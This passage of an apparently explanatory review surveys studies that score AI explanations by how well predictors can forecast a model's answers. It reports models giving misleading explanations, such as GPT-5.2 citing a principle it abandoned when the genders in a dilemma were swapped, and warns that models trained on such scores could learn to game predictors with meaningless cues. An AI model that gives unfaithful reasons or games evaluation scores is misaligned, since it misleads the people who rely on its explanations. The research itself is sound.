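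| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Every model's explanations helped. The first two rows show the lowest and highest of the 18 results, and the highest came from a fairly small model. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose steadily with size, but the larger commercial models showed no such trend.

The results held up when Mayne and colleagues changed the method. One model's normalised gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9% across three wordings of the prompt, and leaving out any one predictor barely changed the ranking of the models. They also checked how far randomness limits the score, since a model whose answers vary from run to run can't be fully predictable. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The actual figure was 35.6%, so most of the gap to 100% has another cause. For the Qwen models,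 the explanations written for users also helped predictors more than the models' own step-by-step reasoning, although the reasoning was over five times as long.

The normalised gain differed widely between topics. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle against taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

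All five predictors guessed wrong after reading about 6% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, which is a little strong, because their definition includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. In questions about people's incomes, these failures were more common when the two cases differed in education, but not when they differed in race or sex. This is some evidence that the models were not mainly hiding social bias.

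### What a gain proves

A positive gain means the explanation gave these predictors useful information about the model's behaviour on similar cases, beyond what the original answer gave them. A false but persuasive reason tends to lower the score, as it does in simulation tests on people.

A gain doesn't prove that the explanation came from the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The replacements produced normalised gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations, so 88% to 95% of the benefit remained. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining difference, which was statistically significant in every family, as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

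That conclusion is plausible, but the similarity of the two scores is just as important. Models trained on similar material may decide for similar reasons, so an explanation borrowed from one could be accurate for both. Alternatively, any sensible argument for the original answer may help the predictor. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Explanations also made predictors less likely to expect a change when the explained model gave the same answer to both cases. Predictors made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Telling predictors only how often the model keeps its answer might have prevented some of the same mistakes, so that would be a useful control.

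The gain also depends on the predictor. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 percentage points with them, while the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12. Normalising reduces this difference but doesn't remove it, as the normalised gain calculated from average accuracies is about 23% or 24% for the two stronger predictors and 33% to 36% for the others. So two explainers can be compared only if the same predictors are given explanations from both.

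An explanation can still score well on predicting outputs while giving the wrong reason for them, as happened in the bail study. Mayne's pairs are well suited to detecting this because they differ in so few features. But if the feature an explanation names always changes together with the one the model uses, no pair of real cases can show which of the two the model relies on.

### Simulated users and real ones

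Researchers have used simpler programs as stand-ins for people. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate program for each kind of explanation and each stated use. Each program received the information a person would get in a user study and learned from examples to give the right answer. The researchers then compared the programs' accuracy with people's on three tasks. They took the human results for the first task from Hase and Bansal and recruited 20 people per kind of explanation for each of the other two.

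| Task | Information | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Say whether increasing a feature raises the output | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | Generalised additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
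| | Generalised additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The programs identified the explanations that helped people most, but greatly overestimated how much they would help. On the second task, some people learned to use LIME and others never did. People with SHAP did worse than chance, perhaps because they took a positive contribution to mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. The program didn't make this mistake because it had no built-in interpretation of the numbers.

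The first task is a less convincing comparison. Hase and Bansal hid explanations during the test, but the program was given the explanation of the case it had to predict, so it may have inferred the answer from LIME's numbers.

Valerie Chen and colleagues wanted to use simulated users to choose explanations for a user study, but warned that small differences between explanations in simulation may not carry over to people. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to fraud detection. The simulated users found no significant difference between three explainers, and an earlier study with people had not found one either. This agreement is weak support for the method, because the human study was small and could have missed a difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concluded that replacing people with simulations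 was not yet realistic, partly because cognitive biases affect human decisions.

Language models seem to resemble people more closely when the people follow strict rules. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked annotators what a model's explanation logically implied about its answers to other questions. For example, a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly should also say that penguins can fly. The annotators first passed a qualifying test, and could decline to predict when the explanation implied nothing. On general knowledge questions, GPT-4's agreement with the annotators was 0.486 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.504. GPT-3.5 was a worse substitute, at 0.339.

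Predictions based on the explanations matched the model's real answers about 80% of the time on these questions. Nobody made the predictions without explanations, so this figure doesn't show how much the explanations helped. Yanda Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were, and the correlation between plausibility and correct predictions was only about 0.01 to 0.02. Raters' scores correlated with each other at almost 0.4, so inconsistent ratings can't explain a result so close to zero. The result supports Herman's concern about approval, although it suggests that choosing explanations by approval yields ones of about average quality, not unusually bad ones.

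A newer comparison, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that ordinary readers behaved quite differently from models. Twenty-eight volunteers and two language models predicted answers to altered versions of yes-or-no questions. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The average gain in accuracy was about 15 points for the stronger model, GPT-4.1, and 30 to 31 points for the weaker one, GPT-3.5. On the questions both answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time.

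Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but people always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7% when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. Much of the increase came because it attempted 91.4% of the questions instead of 56.6%. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. If the questions it declined had been answered by coin toss, its accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%. This halves the gain to 16 points, but people gained only one point on questions of the same type.

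The volunteers' notes show how an explanation could mislead them. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would also judge police officers to be in danger. The comparison was plausible but did not determine GPT-4's next answer, and the volunteer's conclusion replaced a simpler guess that had been right.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

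Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models to test concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier through patterns in its internal activity and label each pattern with, for instance, the words that trigger it most strongly. The language model receives a description of the task and examples with the classifier's answers, sometimes with explanations, and then predicts the classifier's answers to new examples with no explanations shown. Using GPT-4o mini, the researchers compared methods across 24,560 settings for about $7. One method, SVD, did well on several computed measures, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's answers.

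ConSim's lead author later found two serious problems with this kind of test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and other colleagues gave language models only the task and the names of the possible classes, without examples or explanations. On several datasets the models still matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a model that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. To score 70%, it also had to repeat at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

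$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The stand-in models therefore shared some of the classifier's tendencies before they were given any information about it. Adding explanations changed their answers little. In a task about professions, one explainer described the class "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with both.

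ConSim tries to prevent such guessing by replacing the class names with labels like "Class_0". But an explanation can then score well just by revealing what the label stands for. The researchers tested an explanation that only linked "Class_0" to "surgeon", and it beat every real method. They recommend including such a baseline, using several predictors, and choosing difficult tasks on which the classifier makes many errors. Explanations helped most clearly when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. None of the predictors tested had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering, so larger models may make better use of the explanations.

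A language model may also favour explanations from models in its own family. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can exploit patterns in artificial test cases, including by preferring their own writing. In Mayne's experiment, the Gemma predictor seemed to do relatively well with explanations by Gemma models, but the two OpenAI predictors had no such advantage with explanations by GPT-5 models.

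Researchers often describe an internal feature of a language model in words and then ask another language model to check the description. The checker sees snippets of text with some words or word fragments marked, and decides whether the marked parts fit the description. Xupeng Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a rule could score higher than these checkers by counting the marks, without understanding the text. In one large public collection, snippets that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. A counting rule that was given the number of marks in the non-activating snippets scored 96.9%, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 83.8%. On 500 new features, a version without that information scored 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

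Xupeng Chen did not find that the language models used the number of marks, or that published rankings were wrong. But a score of 84% is poor evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen recommends publishing the best such rule's score beside the model's, and also testing the model with shuffled descriptions, so that it gets one feature's description when predicting another's activity. On text without these cues, one model's predictions of the features' activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it was given the right descriptions and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones.

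Shortcuts would do more damage if developers trained models on these scores. Yanda Chen and colleagues suggest such training as a way to improve explanations, as do Mayne and colleagues. It would remove human approval from the reward, but a model could learn to write whatever helps a particular predictor, including cues that mean nothing to people. Developers would need to check the results with human readers and with predictors not used in training.

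### Fitting a score to people's answers

Researchers can also collect people's answers first and look for a formula that predicts them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) offers more than 130,000 human responses for this purpose, from experiments on the internal units of image models. Each response records a person's choice, confidence and reaction time. If a formula could predict how easily people understand a unit, researchers could use it to score new models without recruiting anyone, and developers could even train models to score well on it.

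Such a formula is hard to find. The researchers tested two plausible ideas, that people understand a unit better if it responds to one clear spot in an image, or if it responds only to rare and specific content. Neither property was meaningfully related to how well people did. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, such as how clearly the examples of a concept share a theme, and compares these measures with people's perceptions in user studies.

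A score fitted to people's ratings would build in their preferences, which was Herman's worry about functional metrics, while one fitted to their predictions of a model's decisions would measure what helped them predict. The score would also depend on whose answers it was fitted to. A sentence that explains "credit utilisation" might help a loan applicant a great deal but add nothing for a data scientist who knows the term or a language model that can already define it. A bank that wanted to score its letters automatically would have to fit the score to answers from people like its applicants, and collect new answers when the letters or the applicants changed.
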